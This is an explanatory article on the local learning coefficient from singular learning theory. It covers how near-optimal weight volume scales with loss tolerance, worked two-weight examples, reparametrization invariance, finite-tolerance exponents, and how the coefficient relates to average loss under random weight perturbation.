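# What the local learning coefficient says about a trained network: basin volume, robustness to weight perturbation, and compressibility

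## Loss basins, degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss around one setting of its weights. Roughly, it measures how much room the weights have to move before the network performs noticeably worse, and how fast that room shrinks as the allowed drop in performance gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Watanabe defined a learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) narrowed it to the neighbourhood of a single solution and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks. Lau and colleagues published the final version at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

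The aim is to measure how complex a trained network is. The number of weights is a poor measure, because engineers can often delete many of them, or train a much smaller network to copy the large one, with little drop in accuracy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) points out that the loss is a poor measure too, because two networks may reach the same loss when one has memorized its training data with a large fraction of its weights and the other has found a general solution that needs only a few.

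### Weights, loss and excess loss

A trained network's d weights (counting biases as weights) are the coordinates of a point w in d-dimensional space, and training moves that point. The loss is the height above each point, and it is lower where the network predicts better.

The training loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over n training examples, where p(y|x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct output y for the input x. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the entire distribution from which the examples came. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has this form, and so does mean squared error under an assumption of Gaussian noise. Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the theory needs the population loss because the exact shape of the training loss depends partly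 on which sample one happens to draw. Experimenters have only a sample, so they must work with L_n.

A local minimum of the loss L is a point w* with no lower loss anywhere in some small ball around it, and the valley around it is its basin. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) is never negative inside the ball.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a data distribution q and a model p is the average of log q(x)/p(x) over data from q. It is zero when the two agree, and it equals the extra code length per symbol from compressing data from q with a code designed for p. The population loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the weights, so the excess loss K(w) is the KL divergence at w minus the KL divergence at w*. If the network at w* matches the data distribution exactly (statisticians then call the data realizable), K(w) is the KL divergence at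 w.

### Regular minima and the volume law

The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum w*, so the excess loss close to w* is approximately ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), where the Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and their sum is the Hessian trace, tr H. A minimum is regular if every eigenvalue is positive, in which case the loss rises quadratically in all directions and the basin is a bowl with elliptical cross-sections.

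Now fix a tolerance ε, the largest excess loss that still counts as nearly optimal. The near-optimal volume V(ε) is the volume of all the weights close to w* with K(w) ≤ ε. In a regular basin each of the d widths is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). For other shapes the answer is less obvious. Watanabe's theory supplies it, drawing on a deep theorem of algebraic geometry (Hironaka's resolution of singularities). If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then

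V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number of at least 1, and c is a constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. A larger m adds a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. When λ is low, many nearly optimal weights remain even at a very strict tolerance.

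At a regular minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures affect only c. Since 2λ equals the number of weights there, one can think of 2λ at other minima as an effective number of weights. Furman and Lau describe λ itself as a kind of fractional dimension.

The law describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and the theorem does not establish how small ε must be for the law to be accurate in a given network. The law also assumes an analytic loss. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh can satisfy this assumption, but ReLU networks may not, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues describe the theory's technical assumptions as sufficient rather than necessary for many of its results.

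### Why networks have singular minima

A minimum is singular if it has a degenerate direction, along which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic or does not rise at all. The Hessian then has a zero eigenvalue, and λ is smaller than d/2.

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to show how this happens. Let

f(x) = a tanh(bx + r) + s,

where a is the neuron's outgoing weight, b its incoming weight, and r and s are biases, so that d = 4. If a = 0, the neuron contributes nothing and f(x) = s for every input. One can then set b and r to anything at all and no output changes. Suppose that the best fit to the data is a constant. The minimum is then a two-dimensional sheet of equally good weights, and from a typical point on it the loss rises quadratically in only two of the four directions. That gives λ = 2/2 = 1 where a regular minimum would have λ = 2 (calculated for this reference).

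*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies this family with any number of hidden neurons and lists the ways a neuron can be redundant. Its outgoing weight may be zero. Its incoming weight may be zero, so that it adds only a constant, which the output bias could supply. Two neurons may also have the same incoming weight and bias, or exact negatives of each other's, so that only a combination of their outgoing weights matters. In all these cases a smaller network could compute the same function, and the weights are called reducible. A reducible setting of the weights belongs to a connected set of settings that all compute the same function, whereas the settings that compute the same function as an irreducible one are isolated and differ from it only by reordering the neurons or flipping the signs of all of a neuron's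 weights.

Statisticians usually apply the word "regular" to a whole model rather than to a single minimum. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the standard definition, which requires that different parameters always give different distributions and that the Hessian of the KL divergence be positive definite everywhere. Nearly every neural network fails this test, if only because reordering its neurons changes the parameters but not the function. But equivalent settings that are isolated from one another don't change the shape of any one basin, and the minimum at an irreducible setting of a tanh network can be regular. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) cites a closely related result of Fukumizu, that the Fisher information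 matrix of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons is positive definite exactly when no neuron is redundant. This matrix is the Hessian when the data are realizable. One architecture therefore has both regular and singular points.

Reducible settings have volume zero, so weights chosen at random would never land on one. They still matter, because training does not choose weights at random. Suppose the network has eight hidden neurons and the target function needs only five. Bioli and colleagues prove that a smaller network cannot reproduce an irreducible one, so every eight-neuron setting that fits the target exactly is reducible, and therefore singular.

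With real data, a trained network may sit near a degenerate point without being on one. In the one-neuron network, let the target be 0.001 tanh(x). The exact solution is regular, with λ = 2. But if the loss is half the mean squared error, changing b and r to any values raises it by at most 0.000002. At tolerances well above 0.000002, the basin behaves like a singular one with λ = 1, and the true exponent appears only at much smaller tolerances (calculated for this reference).

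Degeneracy can also arise without redundant neurons. Some architectures have continuous symmetries, which rescale the weights without changing the function and so create flat directions at every point. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks with polynomial activations at certain points where the set of functions the network can represent is singular. Graziani finds that λ at these points is exactly half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group, with m = 1, so a singularity in the space of functions does not by itself lower λ.

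### What the coefficient belongs to

The weights w* alone do not determine the learning coefficient, because the volume law describes the loss, which also depends on the data and the architecture. The one-neuron network shows how large this effect can be. The table uses squared-error loss, and all its values of λ and m were calculated for this reference.

| Inputs | Target | Solution (a, b, r, s) | λ | m |
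|---|---|---|---|---|
| spread over an interval | tanh(x) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| only −1 and 1 | tanh(x) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| only 0 | tanh(x) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| spread over an interval | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| spread over an interval | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |

The top three rows have identical weights. Varied inputs determine all four parameters. Two input values impose only two constraints and one input value imposes only one, so the remaining directions are free. The bottom two rows show two minima of the same loss with the same λ but different multiplicities. When a and b are both near zero, the loss depends on b only through the product ab, which leaves slightly more low-loss volume than two plain flat directions would.

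Those bottom rows also show why the definition restricts V(ε) to weights close to w*. A ball around (0, 1, 0, 0) large enough to include points with b = 0 contains the more degenerate region and gives m = 2. Lau and colleagues therefore assume, when they connect λ to Bayesian statistics, that no equally good point in the ball is more degenerate than w* itself. Watanabe's original coefficient uses the whole weight space and equals the smallest local coefficient among the global minima.

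λ depends just as much on the architecture. In a network with no hidden neuron, f(x) = s, a constant target gives λ = 1/2, half the value it has in the four-weight network. Lau and colleagues construct a stronger example, partly in reply to a 2023 critique of singular learning theory by Skalse. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16 because the loss is extremely flat near w = 0. So λ measures how precisely this particular model must set its weights to implement a solution, and by itself it doesn't show whether the solution is simple in any broader sense. They suspect that λ may track simplicity more closely in realistic networks, where the weights define an internal algorithm instead of mixing two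 ready-made functions, but they leave that as an open question.

Two minima can have the same loss but different coefficients, even when the architecture and data are fixed. This cannot happen in a regular model, where every minimum has λ = d/2. Urdshals and colleagues stress that each minimum of a singular model can have its own value, and that a small change in the data distribution can drastically alter the landscape. According to *Patterning* (2026), Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, favours the solution with the lower λ when losses are equal.

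### Three readings, and an estimate

λ can be interpreted in terms of volume, perturbation or code length. It is the rate at which the volume of the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. It also determines the average excess loss of weights drawn at random near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). When nβ (the inverse temperature) is large, this average is about λ/(nβ). Finally, λ log n is the leading term in the extra length of a message that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n data points.

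All three concern the exact λ, which nobody can compute for a network of practical size. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list the models with exact results, among them mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks (stacks of layers with no activation function between them). Their own algorithm covers models with two parameters whose KL divergence behaves like a polynomial. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations.

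Researchers who study larger networks therefore report an estimate, λ̂. They start a random sampler at w*, use it to draw nearby low-loss weights, and convert the average rise in training loss into a value for the coefficient. The result depends on the inverse temperature, the strength γ of the pull that keeps the samples near w*, and the sampler's step size and running time, none of which appear in the definition of λ. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient behind their localized estimator equals λ under suitable conditions on γ, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the usual sampler has no guarantee of convergence. When a paper gives "the LLC" of a language model, the number is λ̂, which may or may not be close to λ.

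## How fast the near-optimal volume shrinks

The law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) is easiest to understand with two weights, because the volume is then an area we can compute exactly. Let w1 and w2 each range from −1 to 1, giving a square of area 4, and let the minimum w* lie at the origin.

### Exact areas for simple losses

Suppose K = w1². The weight w2 has no effect, so the near-optimal weights form a strip with |w1| ≤ √ε. The strip is 2√ε wide and 2 high, which gives V(ε) = 4√ε. Comparing this with the law gives λ = 1/2, m = 1 and c = 4.

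The loss K = w1²w2² arises in a network with one neuron, a tanh(bx), whose target is zero. When both weights are small the output is about abx, so the squared error is proportional to a²b². The condition K ≤ ε now says that |w1w2| ≤ √ε, and the region is a cross whose arms run along both axes and get thinner towards their ends. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every point with w1 ≤ √ε qualifies. For larger w1, w2 can go up to √ε/w1. Adding the two pieces gives √ε + √ε log(1/√ε), and the four quarters together give

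V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

As ε shrinks, the logarithm becomes much larger than the 1, so V(ε) ≈ 2√ε log(1/ε). This gives λ = 1/2, m = 2 and c = 2.

For K = w1²w2⁴, Graziani supplies a network. Its one neuron multiplies the input by a, raises the result to the power r and multiplies that by b, so the output is b(ax)^r. If the target is zero, λ = 1/(2r) and m = 1 on this same square. With r = 2 the loss is proportional to b²a⁴, and λ = 1/4. To get the area directly, note that w1 is completely free when |w2| ≤ ε^(1/4), and that otherwise |w1| can be at most √ε/w2². The result is

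V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

The table adds an ordinary quadratic bowl for comparison (all areas calculated for this reference).

| K | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 10⁻² | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 |
| w1² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 10 |
| w1²w2² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 5.9 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 2.8 |

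At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, about 19% of the square is near-optimal for w1²w2⁴, compared with 0.008% for the bowl. The Hessian at the origin does not explain all of these differences. It is the zero matrix for both w1²w2² and w1²w2⁴, but their exponents differ because the shape of the basin depends on higher derivatives.

The constant c depends partly on where the square ends. If w2 ranged only from −½ to ½, the strip for K = w1² would be half as high and c would be 2 instead of 4, while λ and m would stay the same.

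### Why the law holds for other losses

V(ε) divided by the area of the square is the probability that K ≤ ε when the weights are drawn uniformly at random from the square. This makes the exponent easy to derive for any product of powers. If w1 is uniform between −1 and 1, then −log w1² has an exponential distribution with rate 1/2, so it exceeds s with probability e^(−s/2). Likewise, −log w2⁴ has an exponential distribution with rate 1/4. The loss w1²w2⁴ is at most ε exactly when these two independent quantities sum to at least log(1/ε).

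When a sum of independent exponential quantities is very large, it is usually because the one with the lowest rate is very large. Here the lowest rate is 1/4, so the probability falls off like e^(−¼ log 1/ε) = ε^(1/4). With w1²w2² both rates are 1/2, so the two quantities can contribute to the large value in any proportion. The number of possible splits grows with log(1/ε), which produces the logarithm in the volume law. If m quantities have the same lowest rate, the power of the logarithm is m − 1 (derivation made for this reference).

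Most losses are not products of powers, but a change of variables can turn them into products. For example, substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv into the bowl K = w1² + w2² gives u²(1 + v²). A small patch of area A in (u, v) corresponds to a patch of area |u|A in (w1, w2), where |u| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. When |v| ≤ 1, the factor 1 + v² lies between 1 and 2, so it can change c but not the exponent. The loss u² alone would give an exponent of 1/2, but the area factor |u| makes small values of u rarer and raises the exponent to 1. This substitution covers the half of the plane where |w2| ≤ |w1|, and the same substitution with the weights exchanged covers the other half. With d weights, the area factor is |u|^(d−1) and the exponent is d/2, as at every regular minimum.

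Hironaka's theorem guarantees that something similar is possible for every analytic loss. As Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, states it, there is a change of variables under which, near each point, the loss is a product of powers times a function that is never zero. The area factor has the same form. Finitely many such local coordinate systems, or charts, cover the neighbourhood of w*. If the loss in some chart contains u_j^(2k_j) and the area factor contains u_j^(h_j), that coordinate contributes the exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The total volume is the sum over the charts, and the smallest exponent dominates the sum when ε is small. Therefore

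λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all charts and all coordinates,

and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum together in one chart. Since h_j and k_j are whole numbers, λ is rational.

The values of λ and m do not depend on which charts are chosen. *Divisorial persistent homology and volume asymptotics of complex pairs* (2026) explains why this holds for m in a version of the theory for complex variables. V(ε) can be defined without charts, so the power of its logarithm cannot depend on them.

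Finding the charts is the hard part, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe it as generally impractical. This explains why so many theoretical results for neural networks are upper bounds. Because λ is the smallest exponent across all the charts, it can be no larger than the smallest exponent in the charts worked out so far, but an unexamined chart might contain a smaller one. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* obtains its bounds this way.

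For two weights, we can find λ with a drawing. We plot the point (i, j) for each term w1^i w2^j in the loss, shade everything above and to the right of each point, and fill in any dents so that the shaded region is convex. If the diagonal enters the region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. The diagonal enters at (4, 4) for w1²w2⁴, so λ = 1/4, and at (1, 1) for the bowl, so λ = 1. This shortcut can fail in badly chosen coordinates. For (w1 − w2)² it gives λ = 1, but the near-optimal region is a strip and λ = 1/2. Using w1 − w2 as a coordinate gives the correct value. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues finds coordinates in which the shortcut works.

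Many papers define λ through the zeta function ζ(z), the integral of K(w)^(−z) over the weights near w*, instead of through volume. The integral is finite when z is small and blows up as z reaches λ, and m is the order of the pole there. For w1²w2⁴ on the square it equals 4/((1 − 2z)(1 − 4z)), with poles at 1/4 and 1/2 (calculated for this reference). These are the two powers of ε in 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, studies this correspondence for functions of complex variables, where the usual convention makes the exponents twice as large. It was already known that the poles give the powers in the volume's expansion. Grulha proves the converse, that the volume alone determines every pole, with its order and coefficients. The volume function therefore contains more information than λ and m. The other poles contribute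 terms that vanish faster as ε shrinks, but these terms can be large at a tolerance like 10⁻².

### The cost of halving the tolerance

Lau and colleagues use information theory to measure how hard it is to locate the near-optimal weights. They count the yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed if each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Locating these weights inside a ball of volume B around w* takes log₂(B/V(ε)) bits. On the square, at ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 13.6 bits for the bowl and 2.4 bits for w1²w2⁴ (calculated for this reference).

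These totals depend on the size of the ball and on the tolerance, both of which are arbitrary. The increase from halving the tolerance is log₂(V(ε)/V(ε/2)), which does not depend on B. When ε is small, the volume law makes this increase approximately λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. The bowl needs one extra bit per halving, K = w1² needs half a bit, and a network with λ = 10,000 would need 10,000 bits.

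The approximation can be rough when m is greater than 1. Halving ε from 10⁻⁴ lowers the log₂ volume by 0.24 bits for w1²w2⁴, where m = 1, which is close to the limiting 0.25. For w1²w2², where m = 2, it lowers it by 0.41 bits instead of 0.5, because the logarithmic factor still has an effect (calculated for this reference).

### Rescaled weights and the objection to flatness

Researchers used basin width to measure a network's complexity before the LLC existed. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima, which they described as large connected regions of weights with almost constant error, correspond to simple networks that generalize well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness have a serious flaw. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats this flaw as a critical limitation of the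 flat minima hypothesis.

Dinh and colleagues' argument uses a symmetry of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the input doubles the output. Multiplying all the weights going into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights coming out by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. But the curvatures for the incoming weights shrink by a factor of α², and those for the outgoing weights grow by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues prove that, unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of α makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The same function can therefore be flat or sharp by a Hessian-based measure, depending on α.

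They also show that volume is no better as a measure of flatness, even if it covers the entire connected region with loss below the tolerance. They apply the rescaling, with varying α, to a small box of weights in this region. If the layers have different numbers of weights, the right α makes the box's volume arbitrarily large. If they have equal numbers, the volume stays the same, but suitable values of α produce infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the box. Either way the region has infinite volume, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

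The LLC avoids the problem of infinite volume because its definition counts only weights in a ball around w*. Rescaling the weights can still change the volume inside the ball. For example, if the network is a·ReLU(bx) and the target is ReLU(x), then K = (ab − 1)² for positive b, in suitable units. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the Hessian trace is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Near both points the good weights form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip's width is 1.41√ε at (1, 1) and 0.20√ε at (10, 0.1), so a small ball around (10, 0.1) contains about a seventh as much near-optimal volume as one of the same size around (1, 1). But both widths are proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 at both points (calculated for this reference).

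Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies the volume of each small patch by a factor that varies from place to place, but in a small enough ball the factor stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) at every tolerance. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the curve of volume against tolerance by a bounded amount, which can't change the slope that the curve approaches as ε goes to zero. So λ and m stay the same and only c can change. Lau and colleagues point out that the argument depends on taking the limit, and that the volume at a fixed tolerance can change.

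The invariance can fail when a reparametrization has no smooth inverse. Replacing a weight w by v³ turns the loss w² into v⁶, so λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The new model can represent the same functions, but the inverse, v = w^(1/3), isn't smooth at zero, so the proof of invariance doesn't apply.

It also doesn't follow that networks with low λ generalize well, which is what proponents of flat minima hoped to show about flat ones. Watanabe proved a link for Bayesian learning, where the expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n after n training examples, as Furman and Lau explain. For networks trained by gradient descent, Lau and colleagues describe the connection as unknown. Dinh and colleagues' result was a reason to reject any explanation of generalization based on the Hessian or raw volume. That objection doesn't apply to the LLC, but showing that the LLC explains generalization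 would take separate evidence.

### What the exponent leaves out

Rescaling changes c but not λ. A trained network has particular coordinates, though, and c can greatly affect the near-optimal volume around it in those coordinates.

Compare two basins on the same square. Basin A has K_A = 0.01(w1² + w2²), a shallow bowl, and Basin B has K_B = w1². The bowl is regular, with λ = 1, and its near-optimal area is V = 100πε as long as the disc fits inside the square (ε ≤ 0.01). Basin B has λ = 1/2 and V = 4√ε. By its exponent, Basin B should be the roomier one, but this is only true at strict tolerances (areas calculated for this reference):

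| ε | V for Basin A (λ = 1) | V for Basin B (λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.14 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00031 | 0.0040 |

The two areas are equal when √ε = 4/(100π), which gives ε ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Above that tolerance the basin with the higher λ is larger, by a factor of almost 8 at ε = 10⁻². When m = 1 for both basins and their leading terms are accurate, the volumes are equal at ε = (c_B/c_A)^(1/(λ_A − λ_B)). If the exponents are close together, this tolerance can be extremely small even when the prefactors differ only modestly.

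Two regular minima of the same model can differ in volume only through c. The near-optimal region at such a minimum is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where det H is the product of all the curvatures. Some earlier researchers therefore used log det H as a measure of flatness. Lau and colleagues object that log det H is undefined for neural networks. A single direction with zero curvature makes the determinant zero, and the formula then gives an infinite volume. The LLC handles these directions properly, but it ignores how steep the other directions are.

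### The exponent at a finite tolerance

The finite-scale exponent, d log V/d log ε, measures how fast the volume shrinks at a particular tolerance ε. It is the slope of the volume curve on logarithmic axes at that tolerance. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) defines λ as the limit of log(V(aε)/V(ε))/log a as ε goes to zero, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At any positive ε, this ratio is the average finite-scale exponent between aε and ε.

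How quickly this exponent approaches λ depends on the loss. For K = w1², it is exactly 1/2 at every tolerance. For K = w1²w2², it is 1/2 − 1/(2 + log 1/ε), which is 0.35 at ε = 10⁻², 0.41 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at 10⁻⁸. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, measuring the exponent for this loss at any practical tolerance would underestimate λ (calculated for this reference).

Nearly flat directions can cause a much bigger gap. Take 1,000 weights between −1 and 1. Let the loss be the sum of the squares of the first ten weights plus 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the squares of the other 990. The minimum is regular, so λ = 500. But if one sets the 990 soft weights at random, together they raise the loss by only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. At any tolerance well above this amount they are effectively free, and only the ten stiff weights limit the volume. The finite-scale exponent is as follows (calculated for this reference):

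| ε | Finite-scale exponent |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 |
| 10⁻⁸ and below | 500 |

Halving the tolerance shrinks the near-optimal volume by about 5 bits at tolerances anyone would use, and by 500 bits at tolerances too small to matter. The exact λ is therefore a poor guide to this basin's volume at practical tolerances. The four-weight neuron a tanh(bx + r) + s with target 0.001 tanh(x) is a smaller example, since its limiting exponent of 4/2 = 2 appears only at very strict tolerances.

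The finite-scale exponent can also be larger than λ. For example, the single-weight loss K = w⁴/(w² + 10⁻⁶) behaves like 10⁶w⁴ near w = 0, so λ = 1/4. When w² is much larger than 10⁻⁶, K is nearly w², so the exponent at tolerances well above 10⁻⁶ is close to 1/2 (calculated for this reference). A direction can thus be degenerate only in a region so small that the degeneracy makes no difference at the tolerance of interest. You cannot tell from a slope measured at one tolerance whether it is above or below λ, but measurements at several tolerances can at least show whether the slope is still changing.

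## How the loss responds when the weights are perturbed

The near-optimal volume V(ε) has a sharp cutoff at excess loss ε. If we replace it with a gradual one, the volume law becomes a result about random perturbations.

Suppose we draw weights at random from the ball around w*, with probability density proportional to exp(−tK(w)), where t = nβ is the inverse temperature. The larger t is, the less likely we are to draw weights with high excess loss. For large t, the average excess loss of the drawn weights is about λ/t.

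### From volume to average loss

A probability density must integrate to 1, so we divide exp(−tK) by its integral over the ball, Z(t). To compute Z(t), group the weights by their excess loss. The weights with excess loss between ε and ε + dε occupy a volume V′(ε)dε, and each of them contributes e^(−tε), so

Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tε) V′(ε) dε.

This is the Laplace transform of V′, which Lin calls the state density. When m = 1, the volume law gives V′(ε) ≈ cλε^(λ−1). Substituting s = tε takes t out of the integral as a factor t^(−λ), and the remaining integral over s is a constant. When m is larger, the factor log(1/ε) becomes log t − log s, and log t dominates for large t. The result is

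Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1), with C = cΓ(λ + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, points out that a classical theorem of Karamata connects this law to the volume law. The theorem works in both directions, so each law implies the other.

The average excess loss is the integral of K exp(−tK) divided by Z(t), which equals −d(log Z)/dt. Differentiating the approximation for log Z gives

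average excess loss ≈ λ/t − (m − 1)/(t log t).

Differentiating an approximation is not always valid, but we can check the result directly by applying the same substitution to the integral of K exp(−tK). This gives λC t^(−λ−1) (log t)^(m−1), and dividing by Z(t) gives λ/t again.

The product of t and the average excess loss therefore approaches λ. The table shows how quickly this happens for four losses on the square from −1 to 1 (calculated for this reference):

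| K | λ | m | t = 10² | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Convergence is slowest for w1²w2², where m = 2, because the correction 1/log t is still 0.07 when t is a million.

Furman and Lau describe the same identity in physical terms. If the loss is an energy and 1/t is a temperature, the average energy above the minimum is λ times the temperature, so λ is the system's specific heat at low temperature.

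The perturbations can raise the loss noticeably. To estimate λ, Watanabe sets β = 1/log n, which makes t about 72,000 for a million training examples. If a network has λ = 10,000 and the law is accurate at this t, the average excess loss is 0.14 nats per example (calculated for this reference).

### Why the perturbations fit the basin

Along a direction with curvature h, a perturbation of size w raises the loss by ½hw². Perturbations drawn with density proportional to exp(−½thw²) are Gaussian with variance 1/(th), so the average excess loss is ½h × 1/(th) = 1/(2t), which doesn't depend on the curvature. If a direction has 100 times the curvature, the perturbations along it are typically 10 times shorter and raise the loss by the same amount on average. With d such directions, the total is d/(2t), which is λ/t with λ = d/2, the value for a regular minimum.

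If K = w^(2k), the typical perturbation is proportional to t^(−1/(2k)) and the loss rises by 1/(2kt) on average, so the average increase depends on the exponent. At t = 10⁴, the root-mean-square perturbation is 0.007 for w², 0.058 for w⁴ and 0.12 for w⁶ (calculated for this reference). Perturbations go much further along flatter directions, but these directions add less to the loss. If a direction is completely flat, the weight can take any value inside the ball without raising the loss.

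When the loss is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, the average increases in loss add up, and so do the values of λ. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) derives this for sums of powers. Lin proves a more general version for any two analytic losses on separate weights, and shows that if their multiplicities are m₁ and m₂, the combined multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.

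Larsson studies the loss w1^(2k₁) w2^(2k₂) by following the Langevin equation, in which the weights constantly receive random kicks, equally strong in all directions, while the gradient pushes them back towards lower loss with a strength proportional to t. Near the line w2 = 0, but away from the origin, w2 fluctuates much faster than w1 moves, so one can treat w1 as fixed and average the loss over the fluctuations of w2. This average is 1/(2k₂t), whatever the values of w1 and k₁.

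For w1²w2⁴ this average is 1/(4t) near the line w2 = 0 and 1/(2t) near the line w1 = 0, which matches the local λ values of 1/4 and 1/2. Larsson's heuristic calculation also predicts that weights starting near w1 = 0 drift towards the origin and then stay near w2 = 0, the line with the lower λ. He proves that Z(t) has the expected form near each kind of singular point, but he leaves open whether the process converges to the motion he describes.

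In Langevin dynamics, random noise keeps disturbing the weights while gradient descent keeps pulling them back toward lower loss. The loss settles at about λ/t above its minimum, where t is the inverse temperature, so at a given t, a smaller λ means the noise raises the loss less. The noise is equally strong in every direction, but the weights move less in steep directions because the gradient corrects errors there more strongly.

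### Gaussian noise of a fixed size

Now suppose we add noise once and don't repair the damage. Each weight receives an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. At a quadratic minimum the average excess loss is exactly

½σ² tr H,

because each direction contributes half its curvature times σ². Steep directions now cost more than shallow ones, since the noise has the same size in both.

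Lau and colleagues note that this closely resembles their LLC estimator. Both are average rises in loss under random perturbation, and the estimator differs only in its factor nβ and its noise distribution. The Gaussian version comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of predictors with randomly chosen weights. Lau and colleagues question using a Gaussian there, because the distribution proportional to exp(−tK) is far from Gaussian at a singular minimum. When K = w1²w2², for example, the likely weights form a cross.

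The choice of perturbation distribution can reverse the robustness ranking of two basins. For example, K = 100w1² is a steep-sided valley with a flat floor, and K = w1² + w2² is a bowl. The valley has λ = 1/2 and the bowl has λ = 1, so the valley looks more robust by the LLC. But Gaussian noise raises the expected loss by 100σ² in the valley and 2σ² in the bowl, so the increase is 50 times larger in the valley at every σ.

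Two basins can also have the same λ and respond very differently to Gaussian noise. Both w1⁴ and w1²w2⁴ have λ = 1/4 and m = 1, but the noise raises the expected loss by 3σ⁴ for w1⁴ and by 3σ⁶ for w1²w2⁴. Basins with different λ can also have the same expected increase. The bowl w1² + w2² has λ = 1 and the valley 2w1² has λ = 1/2, but both have a Hessian trace of 4 and an expected increase of 2σ².

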